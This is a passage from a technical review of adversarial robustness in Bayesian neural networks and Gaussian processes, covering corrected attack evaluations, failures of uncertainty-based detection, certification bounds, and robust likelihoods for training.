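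The code also averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. This can lead an attack to the wrong perturbation. Suppose there are two classes and three sampled networks. One perturbation lowers the probability of the true class to 10⁻¹⁰ under one network and leaves it at 0.9 under the other two. The average loss is 7.7, but the averaged probability is 0.6, so the label is still correct. Another perturbation lowers the probability to 0.4 under all three networks. The label is now wrong, but the average loss is only 0.92. Maximising the average loss therefore selects the first perturbation, although only the second changes the label.

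The most damaging problem was probably numerical. The networks produced such large scores before the softmax that the computed gradient was zero for many images. For example, if the top score leads every other score by 200, each wrong class has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is also exactly zero. Carbone and colleagues had pointed out that FGSM might still succeed with tiny gradients because it uses only their signs, but a gradient of exactly zero has no sign. These zeros are unrelated to posterior averaging, since any single network with such large scores would produce them.

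Feng's group repaired the attack by removing the extra softmax, attacking the averaged prediction and dividing the scores by 100 during the search. They then tested the altered images on the original network, without dividing its scores. The percentages below are for MNIST.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
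| VI | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The errors may not account for the whole drop. The corrected PGD took 40 steps instead of 15, and the appendix by Feng and colleagues describes the retest at a radius of 0.3, three times the original. The paper does not give a corrected figure for the same network at 0.1, but it does mention a comparison at a fixed radius on Fashion-MNIST. An HMC network's accuracy at a radius of 0.1 was 40% using code from Wicker's group, which contained the same softmax and averaging errors, and Feng's group put the corrected figure at around 6%. Blaas and Roberts also attacked VI networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and found accuracy of at most about 31%.

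The code for Smith and Gal's detection experiment also had the double softmax, along with two errors that directly affected the uncertainty scores. Their network used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity. During testing, batch normalisation should use fixed averages from training, but the code calculated them from the images being tested. Because the code processed clean, attacked and noisy images in separate groups, an image's uncertainty score could depend on its group as well as on the image itself.

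The other error affected the noisy images used for comparison. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them at 1, so nearly all the pixels became 0 or 1 and the network received almost identical images. Its epistemic uncertainty on them was very small, so the detector accepted them and rejected the clean and attacked images, which inflated its scores. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. A stronger attack first made the network misclassify images with dropout turned off, then lowered its uncertainty. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

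Similar problems affected the test of a BNN that Jiaru Zhang's group had trained with an extra penalty to make it more robust. Their code attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average, and the attack's step size was thousands of times larger than the radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.16, the BNN's accuracy under PGD was 11.4% in the original test and 4.2% in the corrected one.

Feng and colleagues recommend two checks that would have exposed several of these faults. The first is to confirm that the gradients never fall to zero during an attack, and the second is to increase the attack radius until the model fails. At an l∞ radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so if a classifier still appears accurate at that radius, the attack isn't working.

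### New tests at standard radii

The corrected figures are for networks that other researchers had designed, so Feng's group also trained their own. They used HMC, VI with an independent Gaussian for each weight, Monte Carlo dropout, and function-space VI. The last method fits a distribution over the network's outputs, and they describe it as the state of the art for uncertainty. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and ten posterior samples per step. The l∞ radii were standard in robustness research: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

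| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 6.73 | – | – |
| VI, weights | 99.21 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 5.50 | 94.75 | 5.25 |
| Dropout | 99.39 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 5.37 | 94.12 | 4.23 |
| VI, functions | 99.27 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 5.45 | 93.48 | 5.18 |
| Single network | 99.34 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 8.02 | 93.46 | 4.74 |

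Every method's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the single network did slightly better than all the BNNs, but the differences are too small to matter.

Under FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD, function-space VI kept 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.0% for the single network. Under PGD, its advantage shrank to less than half a percentage point. A comparison that uses only FGSM, as the one with over 1,000 networks did, can therefore make a network look robust when it only resists one weak attack.

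When attacks at a large radius defeat every model, they don't show which model is more robust at smaller radii. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks over a range of smaller radii, with different priors, learning rates and training lengths. Accuracy varied a great deal with these choices and with the random seed, and BNNs had no marked advantage over single networks. This variation is a reason to distrust small-radius comparisons between one BNN and one ordinary network, including those that favoured BNNs. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas, which found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

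### What the HMC results settle

Neither VI nor dropout computes the true posterior, which might explain why they failed. Bortolussi and colleagues note that VI often understates uncertainty, so its sampled networks may behave much like one network. HMC has no such built-in limit, and in theory it should be the hardest to attack. Yet its accuracy under attack fell to 0.57% on MNIST, about the same as the others.

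How well this answers the reply depends on how close the samples came to the exact posterior. Feng and colleagues trained their HMC network on 10,000 MNIST images. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 gradient steps per sample. The whole run took about 4,000 steps, far fewer than the tens of thousands of passes through the data that Izmailov's group reported for a single sample. The paper also reports the network's accuracy inconsistently, as about 96% in the appendix and 99.26% in the main table. The experiment is good evidence against the kind of HMC that most researchers have the computing power to run, but weaker evidence about the exact posterior.

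Another gap in the evidence is that the HMC run kept only 100 samples, so the attack and the final evaluation had to use the same set. Bekasov and Murray found on the two spheres that fresh samples from an accurate posterior undid most of an attack, but Feng's group do not report a similar test. Finite sampling is unlikely to explain the failures of VI and dropout, which failed just as badly even though they can draw new samples for every prediction.

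The network was also small, with about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust. The theorems concern infinitely wide networks, so a defender of BNNs could argue that the protection appears only at greater width. The result also depends on the prior, and a different one could give a more robust posterior. But either argument would need evidence that a wider network, or one with a better prior, withstands a correct attack.

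Much smaller models avoid the need to approximate the posterior. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked Bayesian linear regressions, whose posterior has an exact formula. In a model of Californian house prices, they tried to push each prediction to twice the average price in the training data. Shifting the eight input features by an l2 distance of 0.2 reduced the typical distance from this target from 2.27 to 0.36.

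They also attacked a BNN with three hidden neurons that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. This network has only 40 weights and biases, so sampling with a form of HMC is far more reliable than in an image classifier. For one wine, a shift of 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. These experiments show that predictions can be easy to manipulate even when the posterior is exact or nearly exact. They do not test the cancellation argument, because that argument concerns directions in which the data barely vary, whereas house prices and wine quality depend on the measured features.

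Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorems, but say the theory does not seem to explain the experimental results. Bortolussi and colleagues maintain that BNNs are more robust than single networks to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The preprint of their paper does not cite the critique, and its attacks still average the gradients of the sampled networks. Its figures therefore need to be retested with the corrected attack before they can count against the results of Feng's group.

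### Why uncertainty need not rise

A BNN that makes errors under attack could still be useful if it signalled when its predictions were unreliable. The usual signal is the entropy H of the class probabilities, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally probable. Feng and colleagues use a standard formula to split it into two parts:

H( E[p] ) = E[ H(p) ] + I(label; parameters)

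Here p stands for the class probabilities under one parameter setting, and E averages over the posterior. The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of the predictions from individual settings, which reflects randomness in the data under the model. The last term is the epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information that Gal and Smith used. It is zero when all the settings give the same probabilities.

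We can apply this to the classifier with three settings, A, B and C, whose posterior weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The middle column below shows the attack that changed the classifier's label from "cat" to "dog". The last column shows a stronger attack, after which all three settings give "cat" a probability of 0.05.

| | Original image | Attacked image | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" under A, B and C | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
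| Averaged probability | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.199 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.447 | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.126 | 0.070 | 0 |

The first attack raises total uncertainty because it moves the averaged probability close to one half. It lowers epistemic uncertainty because the settings' predictions differ less than before. After the stronger attack, all three uncertainty measures are lower than for the original image, so a detector would rate the wrong label as more reliable than it had rated the right one.

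A small perturbation may not move an input far enough from the training data to make the settings disagree, and detection depends on that disagreement. For a GP with the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2λ²), and one noise-free observation, the variance at a distance of 0.1λ from that observation is only 1% of its value far away. The settings can also agree on a wrong answer, as in the problem with 1,001 features, where epistemic uncertainty was zero for every input.

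Arce and colleagues also encountered this effect when they tried to increase uncertainty. They fitted a linear regression with two features to ten observations and looked for a shift that would quadruple the variance of a prediction. Even a shift of length 1 was not enough, because the input lay among the training data, where epistemic uncertainty is low. Near the data, an adversary therefore has an easier task keeping uncertainty low than raising it.

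### Detection under attack

To measure detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and had the network reject those with the highest total uncertainty. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%, and called the result average selective accuracy. If the attack fools the classifier every time, rejecting images at random scores 50. By their calculation, a perfect detector scores 87.5 because it rejects the attacked images first, and the worst possible detector scores 12.5 because it rejects the clean ones first. These limits assume that accuracy changes linearly with the share of images rejected. Calculated exactly, the limits are about 84.7 and 15.3, so a score in the high teens means that detection failed almost completely.

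Two of the three attacks tested, FGSM and PGD, are designed only to change the label. The third, called PGD+, takes 40 steps to change the label and then 40 more to lower the model's uncertainty, while staying within the original perturbation radius.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | – |
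| VI, weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| VI, functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

The detectors coped fairly well with FGSM, since a single step often leaves the image in a region where the prediction is uncertain. Three of the four methods did worse than random on MNIST under PGD, even though PGD does not target uncertainty. PGD keeps raising the loss, which pushes the image past the boundary between classes until the network assigns high confidence to the wrong class. This difference may explain why early studies were optimistic, since several of them used only FGSM.

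HMC on MNIST was the exception, scoring about 60 under the strongest attack, so its uncertainty still helped somewhat in deciding which images to reject. Feng and colleagues write that all the methods failed and came close to the minimum score, which overstates HMC's failure on MNIST. The MNIST result fits the view that a better posterior gives more useful uncertainty, but the advantage is modest. HMC scored 41.3 on Fashion-MNIST, which is worse than random, and a stronger attack might also lower its MNIST score.

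Claims of reliable detection are also open to doubt on theoretical grounds. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that a good detector of adversarial examples could be converted into a robust classifier, though only with an impractical amount of computation. Feng's group conclude that a claim to detect attacks deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to resist them.

### Attacks on uncertainty itself

Adversaries can target uncertainty without changing any label. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, did this for GP classifiers, whose smooth uncertainty is easier to optimise against than that of a BNN. They looked for the smallest l2 perturbation that satisfied two conditions:

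confidence in the wrong class > 0.95

uncertainty at the altered input ≤ uncertainty at the original input

The tests covered spam filtering and four image tasks with two classes each, such as telling threes from eights. The search succeeded on every input, though the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty required only slightly larger changes to the inputs. On threes and eights, it increased the average perturbation from 0.029 to 0.030 in the paper's measure. The task of telling trousers from ankle boots was harder to attack and required much larger changes, at 0.194.

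Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a BNN that had played no part in the search. It misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. When the adversarial examples came from a standard attack on an ordinary network instead, the BNN's errors usually came with high uncertainty. A detector can therefore work against attacks designed for other models but fail against one designed to evade it. The tasks were small, and the GP was trained on only 750 examples, but the result shows that a GP's smoothness does not protect its uncertainty from attack.

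Uncertainty is also used to recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Feng and colleagues gave MNIST-trained networks an equal mix of digits and pictures of clothing, then used PGD to lower the networks' uncertainty on the clothing. The score fell from about 84 to 47 for HMC and to between 15 and 20 for the other three methods. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, all three methods tested scored about 15. Most of the networks rejected nearly all the familiar images before rejecting the altered unfamiliar ones.

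Arce and colleagues extended this kind of attack to both raise and lower a network's uncertainty. They trained a VI network on MNIST and used images of the letters A to J as the unfamiliar inputs. An l2 shift of 0.5 raised the uncertainty on ordinary digits so much that it was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the uncertainty on letters was more difficult, but a shift of the same size still made the two groups hard to separate.

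The ease of raising uncertainty here is compatible with their regression experiment, where the noise was fixed and only epistemic uncertainty could rise. In classification, an adversary can raise total uncertainty by moving an image towards the boundary between two classes, even if all the parameter settings agree about where that boundary is. The network in the digit experiment was very small, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The results still extend those of Feng's group to another way of defeating detection, in which the adversary makes the system reject ordinary inputs.

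Most of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the model, and Feng and colleagues left open how BNNs would fare against an adversary who cannot see the posterior. Arce and colleagues tested this on the wine model, where the adversary tried to raise a wine's estimated value to a target of 3. Adversaries who had the training data but did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as those with full knowledge. At a radius of 0.5, the estimate was typically 0.73 from the target when the adversary had only a third of the data, and 1.36 from it when the adversary had only the seven least informative measurements.

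## Certifying a standard posterior after training

Although Bayesian inference gives no general guarantee of robustness, we can still check whether one trained model is robust at one input. For example, a certificate might prove that a BNN assigns the label "cat" to every input within a radius of 0.01 around a particular photograph. The proof covers only the distribution that the BNN averages over, not the exact posterior. That distribution is the fitted Gaussian if the network was trained by VI, and a finite set of samples if it was trained by HMC.

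### Two properties to certify

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how many of the networks in a posterior are robust individually. Let T be the set of all inputs within the radius, and let S be a safe set of outputs, usually those in which the true class has the highest score. If f_w is the network with weights w, then

P_safe = probability, over w drawn from the posterior, that f_w(x) is in S for every x in T

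Later papers call this probabilistic robustness. Decision robustness is instead a property of the averaged prediction. It holds if the class with the highest average probability is the true class at every x in T. Robust accuracy measures how many inputs are decision robust.

A BNN can have decision robustness even if every network in it can be fooled. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally weighted networks. Each gives the true class a probability of 0.9 throughout the radius, except at one point where it gives 0.1, and this point is different for each network. P_safe is zero because every network fails somewhere. But at least two networks are right at any point, so the average probability of the true class never drops below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.63.

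The model with 700 unused directions is a more realistic case. Its P_safe was almost zero, yet no shift in those directions changed the averaged label. If averaging protects a BNN by cancelling opposite errors, probabilistic robustness does not measure that protection.

The averaged decision can also fail when most networks are robust. With two classes, suppose 60% of the networks always give the true class a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it 0. P_safe is 0.6, but the average probability of the true class is only 0.31, so the averaged decision is wrong. Even a P_safe of 0.98 is not enough if the robust networks give the true class a probability of 0.505 and the other 2% give it 0, since the average is then 0.495.

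Requiring some confidence from each network closes this gap. If S contains only outputs that give the true class a probability above a, Wicker and colleagues show that

a × P_safe ≤ lowest averaged probability of the true class in T

With a = 0.6 and P_safe = 0.9, the average is at least 0.54, which certifies the decision.

### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to certify a single network. It starts with the range of values that each input can take and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the lowest score in the true class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no allowed input can change the label.

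Suppose a network has one input, x = 1, with a "cat" score of ReLU(3x) and a "dog" score of ReLU(2x). At a radius of 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the "cat" score lies between 2.7 and 3.3 and the "dog" score between 1.8 and 2.2. IBP subtracts the highest "dog" score from the lowest "cat" score, which gives a margin of at least 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5 and certifies the label. However, no single input produces both of those scores. Both scores depend on the same x and fall together, so the true minimum margin is 0.9. Because IBP does not account for this dependence, it certifies the label only up to a radius of 0.2, although the label is stable up to a radius of 1. In a deep network, every layer adds an error of this kind to the ranges it receives.

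In a BNN the weights vary too, so we propagate a range for each weight, together called a box, along with the range of inputs. The lowest and highest products of two ranges occur at their endpoints, so finding them takes only four multiplications. Suppose the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the "cat" weight of 3 and the "dog" weight of 2 can each vary by up to 0.2. The "cat" score is then at least 2.8 × 0.9 = 2.52, and the "dog" score is at most 2.2 × 1.1 = 2.42. The margin is at least 0.10, which proves that every network in the box predicts "cat" for every input in the range.

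Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds than interval bound propagation (IBP) because it bounds each neuron between two linear functions instead of two constants. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) reports that the computation IBP requires grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the computation for linear bounds grows with the square of that number. Both also grow with the size of the largest weight matrix.

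### Adding up the safe boxes

To bound P_safe from below, Wicker et al. draw a weight vector from the posterior, build a box around it, and use propagation to test whether every network in the box is robust. They keep the box if it passes. After many draws, they add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes they kept, correcting for any overlap. The sum can't exceed P_safe, since every network counted in it is robust.

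In the cat and dog example, suppose the two weights have independent Gaussian posteriors with means of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.1. The safe box extends two standard deviations each way and contains probability 0.954² = 0.91, so P_safe is at least 0.91. The true value of P_safe is less than a trillionth below 1. A box extending three standard deviations each way would contain more probability, but its lowest margin is −0.10, so it fails the test.

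This conflict becomes severe in large networks. With 100 weights instead of two, a box of two standard deviations contains only about 1% of the posterior probability. For a single box to contain 90% of the posterior of 100,000 independent weights, it must extend 4.9 standard deviations in each direction for every weight. Intervals that wide usually give useless bounds on the output. Using several boxes helps, but each must still be narrow enough to pass the test.

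Each HMC sample is a box of zero width, and a verifier can check the sampled networks one by one. Luca Cardelli's group used sampling in 2019 to give a statistical guarantee for BNNs. Wicker and colleagues object that such guarantees hold only with a chosen probability, which may not be enough for safety-critical uses. In practice, the chance of a wrong guarantee can be very small. If P_safe were 0.959 or lower, the chance that 500 independently drawn networks would all pass an exact check would be less than one in a billion, however many weights the networks have.

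Decision robustness needs a bound on the average. If J₁, J₂ and so on are boxes that do not overlap, the averaged probability of the true class is at least

Σᵢ P(Jᵢ) × (lowest probability of the true class over all x in T and w in Jᵢ)

Weights outside the boxes count as if they gave the true class a probability of 0. In the example, a margin of 0.10 corresponds to a probability of 0.525, so the bound is 0.91 × 0.525 = 0.48, which is too low to certify the decision, although the true average never drops below 0.71. Dividing the box into many small ones would raise the bound to about 0.91 × 0.62 = 0.57, which is enough, but this is practical only because there are two weights.

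The formula also finds the worst input separately for each weight box, whereas a real adversary must choose one input for all the networks. Using smaller boxes doesn't fix this. For the three networks that each fail at a different point, the formula gives 0.1 instead of 0.63. The method therefore ignores the cancellation that Carbone's group proposed as a BNN's main defence. Splitting T into smaller regions and certifying each one would account for the cancellation, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

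### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid this weakness by averaging over the weights before they look for the worst input. Their method uses dynamic programming, which breaks a calculation into a chain of smaller ones. Let z be the activity entering a layer, Wₖ the random weights of layer k, K the last layer, and φ the activation function. Leaving out the constant terms, the method works backwards from the output:

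V_K(z) = E[ softmax(W_K z) ]

Vₖ₋₁(z) = E[ Vₖ(φ(Wₖ₋₁ z)) ]

Each V gives the average final prediction as a function of the activity at that layer, and V₀(x) is the posterior predictive at input x. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, which most VI methods assume.

The averages are still too complicated to compute exactly in a deep network, so the method bounds each V above and below by functions made of flat pieces. With Gaussian weights, a neuron's input is Gaussian for any fixed z, so the average output of a ReLU has a formula. The flat pieces introduce some error at every layer, and bounding the softmax by constants over whole regions of scores adds more.

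The computation needed for the basic method grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons. Dividing the space of neuron activities more finely would tighten the bounds, but the computation would then grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Adams and colleagues found that two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all their experiments.

The bounds can still be too loose to be useful for deeper networks. On a dataset about the movement of a robot arm, the upper and lower bounds on the average prediction were 0.040 apart for a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and an input radius of 0.01. With three hidden layers of the same width, the bounds were 69.5 apart, even though the radius was 20 times smaller.

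### Gaussian processes

A GP has no weights to divide into boxes. In the method of Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, the posterior for the function's value at each input is approximated by a Gaussian, so the class probability depends only on a mean and a variance. For two classes and one common choice of likelihood, the probability of the true class is

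Φ( mean / √(1 + variance) )

where Φ is again the normal cumulative probability. If the mean is at least 0.5 throughout T and the variance is at most 1, the probability is at least Φ(0.35) = 0.64 and the label is certified. This bound loses precision because the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs.

Blaas and colleagues reduce the loss by branch and bound. They split T into two regions, compute new bounds for each, and keep splitting the region with the lowest lower bound. Evaluating the GP at any input in T gives an upper bound on the minimum probability. The search stops when this upper bound and the lowest lower bound are within a chosen tolerance of each other, which takes a finite number of steps. With two classes, the search ends with either a certificate or an adversarial example, unless the minimum probability is within that tolerance of one half.

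In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions the adversary can change, and also with the number of classes. Halving each pixel's range once creates 1,024 regions for 10 pixels and about 10²³⁶ for all 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. The experiments therefore used a two-dimensional dataset, spam filtering, and MNIST digits in which only a few selected pixels could change.

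On these small problems, branch and bound found adversarial examples in three cases where a gradient attack that Grosse's group designed for GPs found none. In the two-dimensional dataset, the attack failed near the chosen point because the gradient there points away from the class boundary. It also failed on an image of an 8 with 10 adjustable pixels and an image of a 3 with three adjustable pixels, even when it could change those pixels by any amount.

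Blaas and colleagues also compared two approximations to the posterior. Expectation propagation, which fits the mean and variance globally, was usually closer to a long HMC run than the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak. On the two-dimensional data and MNIST, the class probability varied about a fifth as much within the radius under expectation propagation. They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes a GP more robust. The evidence for this is limited because they measured the range of probabilities, not whether the label changes. A less confident model can have a smaller range and still make the same errors, as the logistic regression with rescaled weights did.

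Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, derive a bound that holds over the whole input domain rather than at one input. They count only changes from one confident classification to another. Blaas and colleagues note that the bound applies only when the adversary changes a limited number of features, and that it does not account for the GP's uncertainty. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) extends the approach of Blaas's group to regression and to most kernels used in practice.

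### How far the certificates reached

Adams and colleagues report the largest set of results for averaged decisions, certifying VI networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the largest l∞ radius at which they could prove the label stays the same, averaged over 100 test images.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0128 |
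| 1 | 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.0073 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0032 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0007 |

The certified radius shrinks much faster with depth than with width. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the radii are on that scale, none of the three-layer certificates covers a change of even one level. For two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.00007 and 0.00011, less than a thirtieth of a level.

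Feng's group successfully attacked their BNNs at radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The best certificates in the table cover about a twentieth of the MNIST radius and an eighth of the Fashion-MNIST radius. The two studies used different networks, but their results are compatible, because a standard BNN can be provably stable against tiny changes and still fail almost completely at the usual attack radii.

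In 2020, Wicker and colleagues certified probabilistic robustness (P_safe) above 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a radius of 0.001. At the same radius, with 512 neurons per layer, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. For networks with one hidden layer, they used a larger radius of 0.025.

The published version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports less consistent results. In one experiment on MNIST, networks with a single layer of 100 neurons, trained with several VI methods, had low certified values of P_safe even at a radius of 0.001. In another, the values at that radius were above 0.7 for one-layer networks of every width tested, and dropped as layers were added. One of the VI methods appears in both experiments, so the type of inference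 alone can't explain the difference. Wicker and colleagues suggest that posteriors with higher variance are harder to certify because they need wider weight boxes. They obtained useful certificates at larger radii after training with worst-case inputs, but such training doesn't produce a standard posterior.

These certificates date from 2019 to 2024, and current methods may be able to prove more. For ordinary networks, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as the state-of-the-art approach. Such methods could also help with BNNs that use a finite set of samples. The average of 100 fixed networks is a fixed function, so in principle a verifier could treat it as one large network and search for a single input on which the average fails. This would account for cancellation between the networks, but the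 verifier would have to handle a network 100 times larger.

### Not certified, or shown to be vulnerable

A failed certificate does not show that an adversarial example exists. For the MNIST network with one layer of 64 neurons, an earlier method by Berrada's group certified an average radius of 0.0090, while BNN-DP certified 0.0150 for the same network. The smaller radius was therefore due to the earlier method's looser bounds. That method also ignored the tails of the posterior. Adams and colleagues calculate that for a network with two layers of 48 neurons, cutting off each weight at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the posterior probability.

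To show that a BNN is vulnerable, we must find an input within the radius for which the averaged prediction is wrong, or prove that one exists. An upper bound on P_safe is weaker evidence. Wicker's group computes this bound by adding up the probabilities of weight boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtracting the total from 1. They may be unable to prove some boxes either safe or unsafe.

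Wicker and colleagues applied both bounds to a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 40 BNNs, each with a single layer of 125 neurons. The system has so few inputs that they could divide the whole input space into 1.8 million regions and check every one, which took 61 hours. They called a region safe if P_safe was provably above 0.98 and unsafe if it was provably below 0.05. They found 74.0% of regions safe, 20.6% unsafe and 5.9% undecided (the published shares add up to 100.5%).

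They conclude that about 18% of the system's decisions were correct but not robust, by subtracting the 74% of regions certified safe from its 92% accuracy. This counts undecided regions as failures. If accuracy across the regions is also 92%, at most 8% of them are ordinary errors, so at least 12.6% were correct but provably unsafe by the P_safe threshold. That minimum applies to the sampled networks rather than to their averaged advice. More than 95% of the networks must fail somewhere in an unsafe region, but if they fail at different points, their average may still give the correct advice throughout.

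## Building worst-case perturbations into the inference

A certificate can show that a trained BNN is stable or vulnerable at some input, but it leaves the posterior unchanged. The standard likelihood depends on predictions at the training inputs but not near them, so it gives no extra weight to parameter settings that are stable there. A prior can give those settings more weight, but enough data will outweigh it. To get a more robust posterior, we therefore have to make the likelihood, or the loss that replaces it, depend on predictions around each training input.

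### A worst-case loss for logistic regression

Logistic regression shows the effect clearly because its worst case has a formula. Let m = y(w · x) be the log-odds of the correct class. An adversary with radius ε can lower m by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector for l2 perturbations and the sum of absolute weights for l∞ perturbations. The usual log loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the worst-case loss is

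log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖))

Every weight now affects the loss on every training example, even weights for directions in which the data never vary. In the model with 700 unused directions, the standard posterior left those weights at their prior, and the vector of those weights had a length of about 26.5. Suppose that 1,000 training images each have a logit of 4 for their true class, and that the adversary can shift an image by an l2 distance of 0.5 within the unused directions. At a length of 26.5, the worst-case logit is −9.2, so the loss on each image is 9.2 instead of 0.018. If we build the posterior from the worst-case loss, the most probable length drops to about 5.7, or to about 0.85 with 60,000 images. At a length of 5.7, the worst shift lowers a sampled classifier's logit by 2.8, which leaves the label correct.

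In the problem with 1,001 features, the standard likelihood strongly favours the true weights, but the worst-case loss favours the robust setting, which gives the strong feature a weight of 4 and ignores the weak ones. At a radius of 0.2, the true weights have average worst-case log-odds of −12.8 and an average worst-case loss of about 13.0. For the robust setting, the averages are 7.2 and about 0.09. A typical training example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the robust setting by almost 400,000.

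The radius also determines which features are worth using. A positive weight on a feature with mean μy adds μ times the weight to the average log-odds but lets the adversary subtract ε times the weight, so the weight helps only if μ exceeds ε. The weak features have μ = 0.1, so at a radius of 0.2 their best weight is zero. The best weight for the strong feature is 2 × (2 − 0.2) = 3.6, and with enough data the new posterior concentrates on these values.

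### The robust likelihood

Wicker and colleagues apply the same idea to BNNs by changing the likelihood. For a network with weights w, they take the lowest softmax probability of the correct label within the radius, then average over a chosen distribution of radii:

robust likelihood = E over ε of [ min p(y | x + δ, w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

If the radius is always zero, the robust likelihood is the standard likelihood. In the main experiments, the radius was zero with probability 0.25 and a fixed value otherwise, so the robust likelihood was a quarter of the ordinary probability plus three quarters of the worst-case probability.

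In the earlier example, both settings gave a photograph of a cat a 0.95 probability of "cat", but a small shift lowered this to 0.05 under w′. The robust likelihood is 0.95 for w and 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.275 for w′. The prior favoured w′ by three to one, but this one photograph lowers the probability of w′ to 0.46. Averaging over the two settings then gives the shifted image a 0.53 probability of "cat", so the label is correct. Each further photograph of this kind multiplies the odds in favour of w by about 3.5.

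Finding the lowest probability exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Wicker and colleagues use a lower bound from interval bound propagation (IBP) instead. If the bound is above one half, the network is provably correct for every input within the radius of that training input. PGD would give only an upper bound on the lowest probability, so a posterior based on it could favour networks that resist PGD without being robust.

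IBP's drawback is that it favours networks that are easy to verify. In the small network with a "cat" score of ReLU(3x) and a "dog" score of ReLU(2x), the true lowest probability of "cat" at a radius of 0.1 is 0.71, but IBP gives a lower bound of only 0.62. Another network with the same true minimum and a tighter bound would get more posterior weight.

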